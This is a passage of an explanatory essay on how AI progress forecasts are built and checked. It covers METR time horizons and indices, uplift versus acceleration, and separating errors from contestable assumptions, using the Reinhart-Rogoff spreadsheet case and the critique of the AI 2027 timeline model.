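# Outside review and insider judgement in forecasting AI progress

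## What a forecasting model contains, and who counts as an insider

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will gain a specified ability, such as doing all of a software company's programming or running AI research without people. Some forecasters rely on judgement alone. Others build a forecasting model, an explicit calculation that turns data and assumptions into a probability distribution over dates. Readers can check the steps of such a calculation, which they cannot do with a hunch. But nearly every forecasting model needs a few numbers that public data do not determine, and modest changes in those numbers can shift the forecast date by years.

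Much of the evidence that might settle a forecasting model's assumptions is held by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of the people who publish forecasting models work elsewhere. The same three questions therefore recur in disputes about the models: when outside criticism improves a forecast, how to tell a plain error from an assumption on which informed people can differ, and whether people with experience inside frontier developers should set the assumptions.

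The answers matter in practice because companies have begun to tie decisions to the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that can roughly double the pace of AI progress by automating research, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* (2026) that AI labs should have to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since named five elements that any effective AI law should contain. A legislator needs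 at least a rough range of dates to judge how urgent such a law is.

### The parts of a model

A forecasting model has five parts: data, structure, parameters, code and presentation. In March 2025 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a trend simple enough to show how each part affects the forecast date.

METR measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from picking which of four files probably holds a password, which takes a person about a second, to ones that take around 30 hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours,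 and the team used the times of the successful attempts to set the length of most tasks. The team then tested 13 AI models released between 2019 and 2025 on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to task length, and took the length at which that chance was 50% as the model's time horizon.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model from early 2025, that length was about 50 minutes. The figure measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

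Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By extending the line, Kwa and colleagues got a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The middle of that range is easy to reproduce:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours is a 200-fold increase, or about 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes four and a half years, which puts the date in the second half of 2029.

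The data supply the present horizon and the past trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Because the forecast date depends on the logarithm of the horizon, a 55% rise in the starting point brings the date forward by only about four months. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift it by less than two years. Revisions affect the date more when they change the slope of the trend, as happens when estimates fall for older models and rise for newer ones.

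The forecast date also depends on who is timed. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for all the tasks, timing experienced staff instead of newcomers would make the date 16 to 29 months later.

Parameters are the numbers a modeller puts into the model, and here the doubling time has the largest effect. Shortening it from seven months to four brings the one-month horizon forward by about two years, to autumn 2027. Recent experience favours the shorter figure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 update, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed tasks that take a person about a working week. Seven-month doublings would have produced a horizon of roughly six hours by then. The comparison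 is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the gap is much wider than any of the January revisions.

The target horizon is also a parameter, and it is harder to defend. To forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers, a forecaster has to decide what horizon that would require. No benchmark supplies that horizon, and each doubling of it pushes the forecast date back by one doubling time.

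A model's structure is the form of its calculation. The formula above makes the structural assumption that every doubling takes equally long. METR defends this assumption in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on the ground that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The evidence was less clear a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, including METR's horizons, and checked how well each curve predicted later results.

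On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with the line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, two to three times as steep as the other. Epoch AI plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady doubling. Several other curves also fit well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. One of its eight candidates was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Curves that nearly match over the past three years can produce very different forecasts for the next ten.

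The code that turns all this into numbers can have bugs. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following noise. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which shifts the forecast date by about two months at the old pace. This effect was modest, but other bugs could do far more harm. METR publishes its analysis code, so someone outside the organisation could have found this mistake.

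Presentation determines which result readers see and how they interpret it. Kwa and colleagues also measured the horizon at 80% success and found it was about one-fifth as long. A forecaster who headlines the 80% figure reports a date about 16 months later from the same data and calculations.

Readers make mistakes too. The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many people took METR's chart to mean that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The chart covered tidy technical tasks that a computer could score. On METR's 16-point scale of "messiness", the longer tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

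### Indexes, uplift and acceleration

Time horizon becomes hard to measure for the best models, because the test must include tasks that they fail. METR warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Analysts therefore also use capabilities indices, which combine many benchmarks into a single score. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. For a companion index in mathematics, Epoch AI modelled the chance that a model answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is again the logistic curve. Fitting all the answers at once puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

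Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* lists scores including 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149 for OpenAI's o3. Forecasters can use the number of points gained per year, but the zero point is arbitrary, so 140 does not mean "8% more capable" than 130. A high score is also a limited guide to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

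The words "uplift" and "acceleration" cause more confusion than any index. Uplift is how much more an individual worker gets done with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did at an earlier, stated rate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an example of each from Anthropic in October 2026. Staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. After eleven weeks of work with the company's data, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its index had been rising at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

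Doubling the speed of every worker at an AI company would make its AI progress only about 30% faster, by the arithmetic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and faster staff still have to share the same chips. Redwood Research guesses that research output grows as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45, so doubling staff speed without adding chips raises output by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. It also estimates that better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. The company's overall acceleration is therefore ⅔ × 1.46 + ⅓, or about 1.3.

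The exponent is a guess. Redwood Research also treats 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would multiply the pace of progress by 1.15 and 1.4. With the central value, doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood Research believes the required uplift would be about 8 in the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reads Anthropic's statements as implying something nearer 40. Anthropic also expects that doubling the rate of progress would take "far more than a doubling" of productivity per person, but how much more is a very large and contestable assumption.

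Under the same formula, the staff's figure of 12 would imply that Anthropic was moving almost three times as fast as before, which makes the figure doubtful. Either the staff overrated themselves or they meant something weaker by "productive". The input to Redwood Research's formula is how much faster everyone does everything, including meetings and thinking. Being 12 times faster only at the tasks one does with AI is worth much less, since some of those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand. METR (2026) now asks about "speed" and "value" separately in its surveys. Counting code does not solve the problem. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some colleagues at METR dispute even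 that estimate.

### Four properties of an insider

People who say insiders know better may be thinking of any of four properties. Experience of frontier research gives a sense of what delays a project, though that sense becomes outdated as methods change. Current access means knowing unpublished facts, such as the scores of a company's unreleased models. Employment at a frontier developer usually brings access and a duty of confidentiality. A stake, in money or in standing among colleagues, gives a person a reason to prefer one answer.

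80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* credits the heads of AI companies with the best view of the next generation of systems, but discounts their views for selection bias, an incentive to hype and a lack of forecasting expertise. In everyday talk, the word "insider" groups these four properties together, but people have them in different combinations, so the word is a poor guide to whom to believe.

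| Person | Experience of frontier research | Current access | Employment at a frontier developer | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster | Some, at OpenAI until 2024 | None known | No | Reputation for his forecasts |
| titotal, blogger and computational physicist | None known | None known | No | Reputation as a critic |
| METR staff at Anthropic in 2026 | Varies | Yes, for eleven weeks and within limits | No | Good relations with companies that grant access |
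| Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Co-founder of the company |

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario and the timeline model behind it. He worked on governance at OpenAI, so he has more experience of working inside a frontier developer than of training its models, and he left more than two years ago. The blogger titotal, a physicist by training with no inside knowledge, reviewed the model's code in 2025.

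People with access to a company's internal information usually work there, but METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed researchers at Anthropic without being employees. They did so on the company's terms: *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Evaluators can also become employees. One person who worked on METR's time-horizon paper had a job at Anthropic by the time it came out.

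Kaplan has all four properties and, unlike the other people in the table, can release a lab's internal data. In December 2026, Kaplan released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Outsiders can argue about what such a curve means only after someone with access to it and the authority to publish it releases it.

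## How to tell an error from a contestable assumption

Outsiders can check a forecasting model's calculations without seeing any company's internal data, but first they have to separate the calculations from the author's judgements. A critic may object to a model because its author made a mistake, or only because the critic would have chosen a different assumption. These objections can sound much the same in a public argument.

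A clear error is a fault that its author would accept as one whatever they believe about AI. A contestable assumption is a choice that the available evidence does not settle, so informed people can reasonably choose differently. Two questions sort most objections. Would a forecaster who expects AI to replace programmers next year and one who expects it in 2050 both agree that the problem needs fixing? Could they settle the matter by reading the code, data and text or rerunning the calculation, without new evidence about the world? The objection concerns a clear error if both answers are yes, and a contestable assumption if both are no.

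### A toy forecast

Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR trusted its tasks to measure in May 2026, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, or one working month. That is 10.4 times the current horizon, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). This would take 24 months at seven months per doubling, or 14 months at four months per doubling.

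Now suppose the programmer types "log", which in many programming languages means the natural logarithm. The natural logarithm of 10.4 is about 2.3, so the seven-month version gives 16 months instead of 24. The slip moves the date by seven or eight months, and the dispute over the doubling time moves it by ten. Someone who sees only the dates cannot tell which difference comes from an error. Anyone who reads the code can settle the slip in a minute, but they would need evidence from outside the code to judge whether the doubling time is seven months or four.

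The evidence on the doubling time is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), another version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, projects that AI will complete month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if the trend since 2019 holds, but as early as the start of 2027 if the 2024–2025 trend does. A LessWrong forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, accepts the faster trend but predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November 2026 figure of about 3.6 months does not yet show that slowdown. A modeller who picks seven months today is making the contestable assumption that progress will slow, but it would misreport the data to write that horizons have doubled every seven months since 2024.

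### Verification and validation

A number's natural logarithm is always 0.693 times its base-2 logarithm. The faulty program, which uses the natural logarithm, therefore gives the same dates with a seven-month doubling time as a correct program gives with a doubling time of 4.9 months. Comparing their forecasts with events could not show which one is faulty. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, call the problem that different models can produce the same output non-uniqueness.

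Oreskes and colleagues were writing about computer models of groundwater, climate and nuclear-waste sites, which governments had begun to use in setting policy. They argued that a model can be verified, meaning shown to be true, only if it is a closed system, where the fixed meanings of the symbols determine what is true. The mathematical parts of a model can be closed, but the whole model never is, because it includes quantities that people know only incompletely and measurements that themselves rest on assumptions. In the toy forecast, the logarithm can be verified because it is closed, but the doubling time is open.

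Engineers tend to use the words less strictly. For them, verification means checking that a program does what its designers intended, and validation means checking that the model represents reality well enough for its purpose. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argued that people can verify code with high confidence and that validation is the bottleneck. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues would say only that observations confirm a model's results to some degree. Under any of these definitions, most clear errors are failures of verification, and most arguments about contestable assumptions concern validation.

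Oreskes and colleagues give several reasons why a good match with past data is only limited evidence that a model is right. Two errors can cancel each other out. Modellers often tune a model on one half of their data and test it on the other, but the model usually does badly and they tune it again, so the second half is no longer an independent test. An input error too small to notice over the period the data covers can grow large over a longer forecast. They also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events, and none of the five models had predicted accurately.

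A faulty program can also make an accurate forecast. If horizons turn out to double every 4.9 months, the faulty toy program will predict the right month despite its error, while the correct program, set to a seven-month doubling time, will predict one that is too late.

### Cases in between

Many objections fall somewhere between a typing mistake and a difference of opinion. The table ranks six kinds of fault from easiest to hardest to settle.

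| Fault | Example | Would any author concede it? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | Natural logarithm in place of base 2 | Yes | Reading the code |
| Misreported data | A miscounted survey reply | Yes | Checking the original records |
| Text that does not match the code | The text gives seven months, the code uses five | Yes, but only that one of the two is wrong | Reading both, then asking the author which was meant |
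| Curve with impossible consequences | Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Often | Algebra shows the consequence; judgement decides how much it matters |
| Unsupported parameter | A target of 167 hours with no reason given | The missing reason, but not that the number is wrong | Evidence about the number, if any exists |
| Disputed structure | Steady or accelerating growth | No | New data, and sometimes nothing |

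METR's regularisation mistake was partly a mismatch between text and code. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes curves that fit the test results as closely as possible, but until March 2026 the code also penalised steep slopes. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lowered those of weak ones.

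The accelerating curve is harder to judge. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 20% less time, the doublings take 7, 5.6, 4.5 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 35 months, after which the horizon is infinite. Anyone can check the sum, but the curve's author may accept the result, because an infinite horizon could simply mean an AI that can do any task a person could, however long it takes. The author would find it harder to defend the curve's implication that the horizon becomes infinite after 35 months whatever it was at the start.

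When a forecast gives no reason for a parameter's value, a reviewer can prove that the reason is missing but not that the value is wrong. The reviewer can fairly object that the forecast date deserves less confidence than its author gave it, but replacing the author's guess with the reviewer's own does not correct an error.

Sometimes everyone agrees that an error exists, but closer inspection can't correct it. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy, and many of the longest tasks probably take less time than METR recorded, which inflates the time horizons of the best AI models. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that removing the noise would lower the top horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

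### What each check can find

A reviewer can start by rerunning the author's code, which shows whether the published numbers came from the published program and data. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code, so the faulty toy program will give 16 months every time. To catch the mistake with the logarithm, the reviewer has to read that line of code or write the calculation again from the description.

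Extreme or very simple inputs can expose an error even when the code is secret. If the target is twice the present horizon, the toy forecast should return exactly one doubling time, seven months, but the faulty version returns 4.9. METR ran a similar test on its own method. It altered the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than the model's real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few odd failures there flatten its slope, which moves the 50% point further out. The drop came from an awkward property of the chosen curve, not a coding error.

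Changing a forecasting model's starting point is a good way to expose faults in its structure. If horizons double steadily every seven months, an AI that starts with a one-minute horizon needs 93 months to reach 167 hours, while an AI that starts at 16 hours needs 24 months. On the accelerating curve, the weaker AI reaches 167 hours only about 15 months after the stronger one, although its starting horizon was 960 times shorter. A forecaster who sees that figure may well decide that the curve does not reflect what they believe. Critics used this check against the AI 2027 model in 2025.

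A backtest runs the model from an earlier date, using only what its author could have known then, and compares the forecast with what happened. METR's seven-month trend fails this check because it implied a horizon of only about six hours by November 2026. But the failure does not show whether the problem was the doubling time, the assumption of steady growth, or METR's change of tasks in between. Backtests are also poor at catching mistakes. The program with the wrong logarithm would have forecast about 15 hours, which is closer to the truth than the correct program's forecast.

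Replacing one component of a model while leaving the rest alone shows how much that choice affects the result, but not which choice is better. The test is easy to do badly because modellers often change several things at once. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved to new evaluation software. METR had to separate the effects of these changes before anyone could interpret the revised horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. When METR later replaced the logistic curve with other reasonable ones, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 35%, more than the regularisation mistake had ever changed them.

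A reviewer can sometimes compare rival curves by how well they predict held-out data, meaning results hidden during fitting. METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best. METR arrived at the shared slope after trying a penalty that pulled each model's slope towards the average instead of towards zero, and finding that predictions kept improving as the penalty got stronger. So penalising slopes was sensible, but the old code had pulled them towards the wrong value. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the test only narrowed the choice.

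### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis means changing inputs, one at a time or several together, to see how much the result changes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, define it more narrowly, as dividing the uncertainty in a result among the inputs that cause it. They use "uncertainty analysis" for finding how uncertain the result is.

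Many modellers change only one input at a time, which can mislead even in the toy forecast. Suppose the target might be 2,000 hours, a working year, instead of 167. Starting from the 24-month version, a four-month doubling time takes off 10 months and the longer target adds 25. Adding those effects together suggests 39 months, but changing both inputs at once gives 28. The forecast multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings needed, so a shorter doubling time also reduces the months that the longer target adds.

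Changing the inputs together allows a fairer division. For each input, the usual measure is

S = V(E(y | x)) ÷ V(y)

where y is the forecast, x is the input and V is the variance, a measure of spread. In words, the analyst fixes one input, averages the forecast over all the others, and sees how much that average varies as the fixed input changes. Let the two targets and the two doubling times all be equally likely and independent, which gives four possible forecasts of 14, 24, 28 and 49 months. The target then accounts for 59% of the variance, the doubling time for 37%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 4%. On these assumptions, a forecaster would gain more from pinning down the target than from another year of arguing about the trend.

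The one-at-a-time method explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as a model gains inputs. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs it misses more than 99.75% of them. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and concluded that 42% had failed to explore their inputs properly.

Varying all the inputs at once also reveals outright bugs. If the forecast date changes a lot with an input that shouldn't matter, the reviewer has found either a surprising feature of the model or a mistake in it. Saltelli and colleagues remark that such an analysis usually uncovers errors.

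The method does not show which value of an input is right, and it tests only the inputs that somebody chose to vary. In the example above, nobody varied the assumption that all doublings take equally long. Modellers also choose the ranges and can narrow them until they get a tidy answer, so Saltelli and colleagues recommend auditing where the ranges came from when a policy depends on the result.

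### Growth in a time of debt

In one well-known economics dispute, the critics could quantify each fault. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010) that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year between 1946 and 2009. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited their work to support austerity.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, tried to reproduce the figures for a course. The public data were not enough, and he asked three times for full documentation before Reinhart sent the working spreadsheet, according to Pollin (2014) in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) then put the average at plus 2.2% in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*

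Two of the four sources of the 2.3-percentage-point difference were errors. A spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped five countries (alphabetically, Australia to Denmark), and someone copied one of New Zealand's figures as −7.9% instead of −7.6%. The other two sources were choices. Reinhart and Rogoff left out the first post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight, however many years it had spent with debt above 90% of GDP. Herndon and colleagues instead gave equal weight to every year of every country.

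| Faults present | Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet slip only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Country weights only | 1.9% |
| Slip and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Slip and country weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus the copying error | −0.1% |

The excluded years and the weights together account for 1.9 of the 2.3 points. The spreadsheet slip adds 0.3 and the copying error 0.1. These shares depend somewhat on the order in which the faults are corrected, but the slip never accounts for more than a small part of the total, between 0.2 and 0.5 points. Pollin agreed that if the slip had been the only fault, there would have been nothing of substance to discuss.

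Two modest choices had a large combined effect in the case of New Zealand. Its growth averaged 2.6% a year over its five years of high debt. Leaving out 1946–49 left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because each country was weighted equally, that single year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

Reinhart and Rogoff's replies largely matched the distinction between error and assumption. In *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, they accepted the spreadsheet slip at once, with the words "Full stop," but defended their weights as natural, because counting every year equally would let Greece and Japan dominate the average. Informed people can disagree about the weights. Herndon and colleagues preferred their own but conceded that 19 years in one country may not carry 19 times the information of a single year.

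The excluded years are a harder case, because inspection proved that they were missing but not why. Reinhart and Rogoff said that they had only just added the New Zealand data and had not yet checked its quality. In a second reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff* (2013), they "adamantly deny" the charge of selective omission. Herndon and colleagues objected that the paper had kept US data for the same years, when the US economy was mostly shrinking. Reinhart and Rogoff included the New Zealand years in their later work, so readers can see that the first average was incomplete without deciding on the motive.

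Once the omitted years are restored and the mistakes corrected, the choice of weights matters much less. Average growth above the 90% debt threshold is 1.9% with Reinhart and Rogoff's weights and 2.2% with their critics', and neither is near the published −0.1%. The wider claim that high debt goes with slower growth held up better. With either set of weights, average growth above the threshold was still about one percentage point lower than in the band just below it. Reinhart and Rogoff said they had always relied on medians in public, but their own corrected medians for the period showed a gap of only 0.4 points.

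### Whether AI progress has sped up

Whether AI progress has changed pace is a dispute over structure, and data have settled part of it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its index had grown 90% faster since April 2024, and found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. A bent line always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit alone is weak evidence that the pace changed. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore judged its eight candidate curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them.

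To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to an early stretch of data (up to January 2024 for METR's horizons) and measured how far its predictions missed the later results. It then added the next result to the early stretch and repeated this until the data ran out. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. To check whether the ranking depended on a few lucky data points, it dropped results one at a time or in blocks and counted a curve among the best if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of new releases can look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

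On Epoch AI's index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, a single steady trend since 2023 made worse predictions than accelerating curves. A modeller who assumes that one rate held on these measures from 2023 to early 2026 now contradicts good evidence. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because companies haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But the benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

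The test did not settle the present growth rate. For METR's horizons, a pair of straight lines did best, which implies a doubling time that shortens once and then stays constant, as in the four-month version of the toy forecast. Curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well. The longest predictions in the test reached only 12 months ahead, and the fits diverge most after that.

It also could not show how far the speed-up extends. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The cause is also uncertain, because within the same few months models began to reason at length, use more computing power per answer and undergo more reinforcement learning.

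None of the eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. METR explains that an S-shaped curve is hard to test because its early part looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster who expects progress to flatten has to argue from something other than the trend, such as a coming shortage of chips or money, and Epoch AI's test is not evidence for or against that argument.

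## The 2025 critique of the AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at a leading American company in March 2027 and far surpasses people in every field by the end of that year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The authors backed the story with a forecasting model and released its code. In June titotal posted a critique nearly as long as the model's write-up and called the model bad in the title. The authors answered almost every point and measured how far some corrections moved their dates, so readers can compare how much the errors and the disputed assumptions affected the forecast.

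### Two models of one milestone

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built two models of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, only much faster and more cheaply. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland explains that a company would have to be indifferent between having the AI and having 30 copies of each of its programmers, all working 30 times as fast.

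The simpler model extended METR's time-horizon trend from early 2025, when the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes, using a central doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters set the target horizon by judgement, with Jurkovic choosing 1.5 working months and Lifland 10 working years. In 45% of Lifland's simulated runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Doubling times stayed constant in another 45% and grew longer in the remaining 10%. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortened the whole timeline to allow for AI speeding up AI research. With Lifland's parameters, the median date was August 2027.

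The authors preferred a second model, benchmarks and gaps. It starts by estimating when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research engineering. From that date, it extends the time horizon to about half a working month. It then adds time for several gaps between well-defined test tasks and a programmer's real job, such as coping with very large bodies of code. The authors' central estimates for these gaps totalled about 24 months, before any speed-up from AI research. The median forecast with Lifland's parameters was December 2028. Because this model contains most of the simpler one, titotal spent more effort on the simpler one.

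### Code and graphs that departed from the model

The error with the largest effect was in the code that models how AI speeds up research. Lifland's central estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start of the simulation and would make it 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrived. The code filled in the values between in steps of equal ratio, so the multiplier halfway along was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06.

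titotal ran this calculation backwards, a check known as a backcast. For past years it gave multipliers below 1, as though researchers without AI had once worked more slowly than researchers without AI. It also implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic had put the gain from chatbots and coding assistants at 3% to 30%. A reader needs no opinion about AI to see that both cannot be right.

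Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo called this a bug in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025. Lifland had meant to apply the equal ratios only to the part of the multiplier above 1, which runs from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back. That gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point, and the multiplier can never fall below 1. Fixing the bug alone moved the median back by nine months. Anyone could confirm the error by comparing the code with Lifland's stated intention. Yet in their first reply, in June, the authors had set this part of the critique aside, saying the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable.

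The same part of the model contained another mistake, which titotal had not identified despite calling the equation unjustified. Lifland told AXRP that the team had assumed doubling research speed would double software progress for as long as the faster research continued. Easy discoveries run out, so the same research speed produces less progress later.

A graph on the AI 2027 website caused more embarrassment. It showed a rising curve of time horizons with the results of real AI models plotted along it, but titotal found that neither of the two forecasting models had produced the curve. The caption described each doubling as taking 15% less time than the last, while the forecasting model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted the two oldest AI models. When new OpenAI results landed on the curve, Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten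 the scenario's prose, both cited them as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call.

Lifland then plotted the curve against simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it lay at the edge of those runs. He had intended to replace the curve with a real run before publication but ran out of time. Months later the authors discovered a further bug, in which the code shortened each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The AI Futures Project apologised but argued that the false graph had understated its case. The curve rose faster during 2025 than the model's central path, so new AI models that only matched the curve were ahead of the real forecast. This argument is sound for the pace of doubling but, as the authors acknowledge, it is little evidence of whether doublings are getting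 shorter.

titotal also accused the write-up of misrepresenting the code. The authors rejected that word but edited several passages. One concerned the runs labelled "exponential", which grew faster than exponentially once the model added AI's help with research. The write-up now specifies that the label applies before that adjustment.

### A curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date

The 10% shortening matters more than any of these slips. If the first doubling takes a time d, then n doublings take

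d + 0.9d + 0.9²d + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹d = 10d(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10d. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around the start of 2029, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI research. titotal rearranged the formula to give the horizon at a chosen date. For 2030, the result was a complex number, −2542 − 11372i, because the formula has no meaning for dates that late.

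Most of the doublings fall close to that limit, so a forecaster can add many more of them at little cost in time.

| Start and target | Doublings | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 working years (Lifland) | 16 | 72 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 working months | 46 | 207 months | 45 months |

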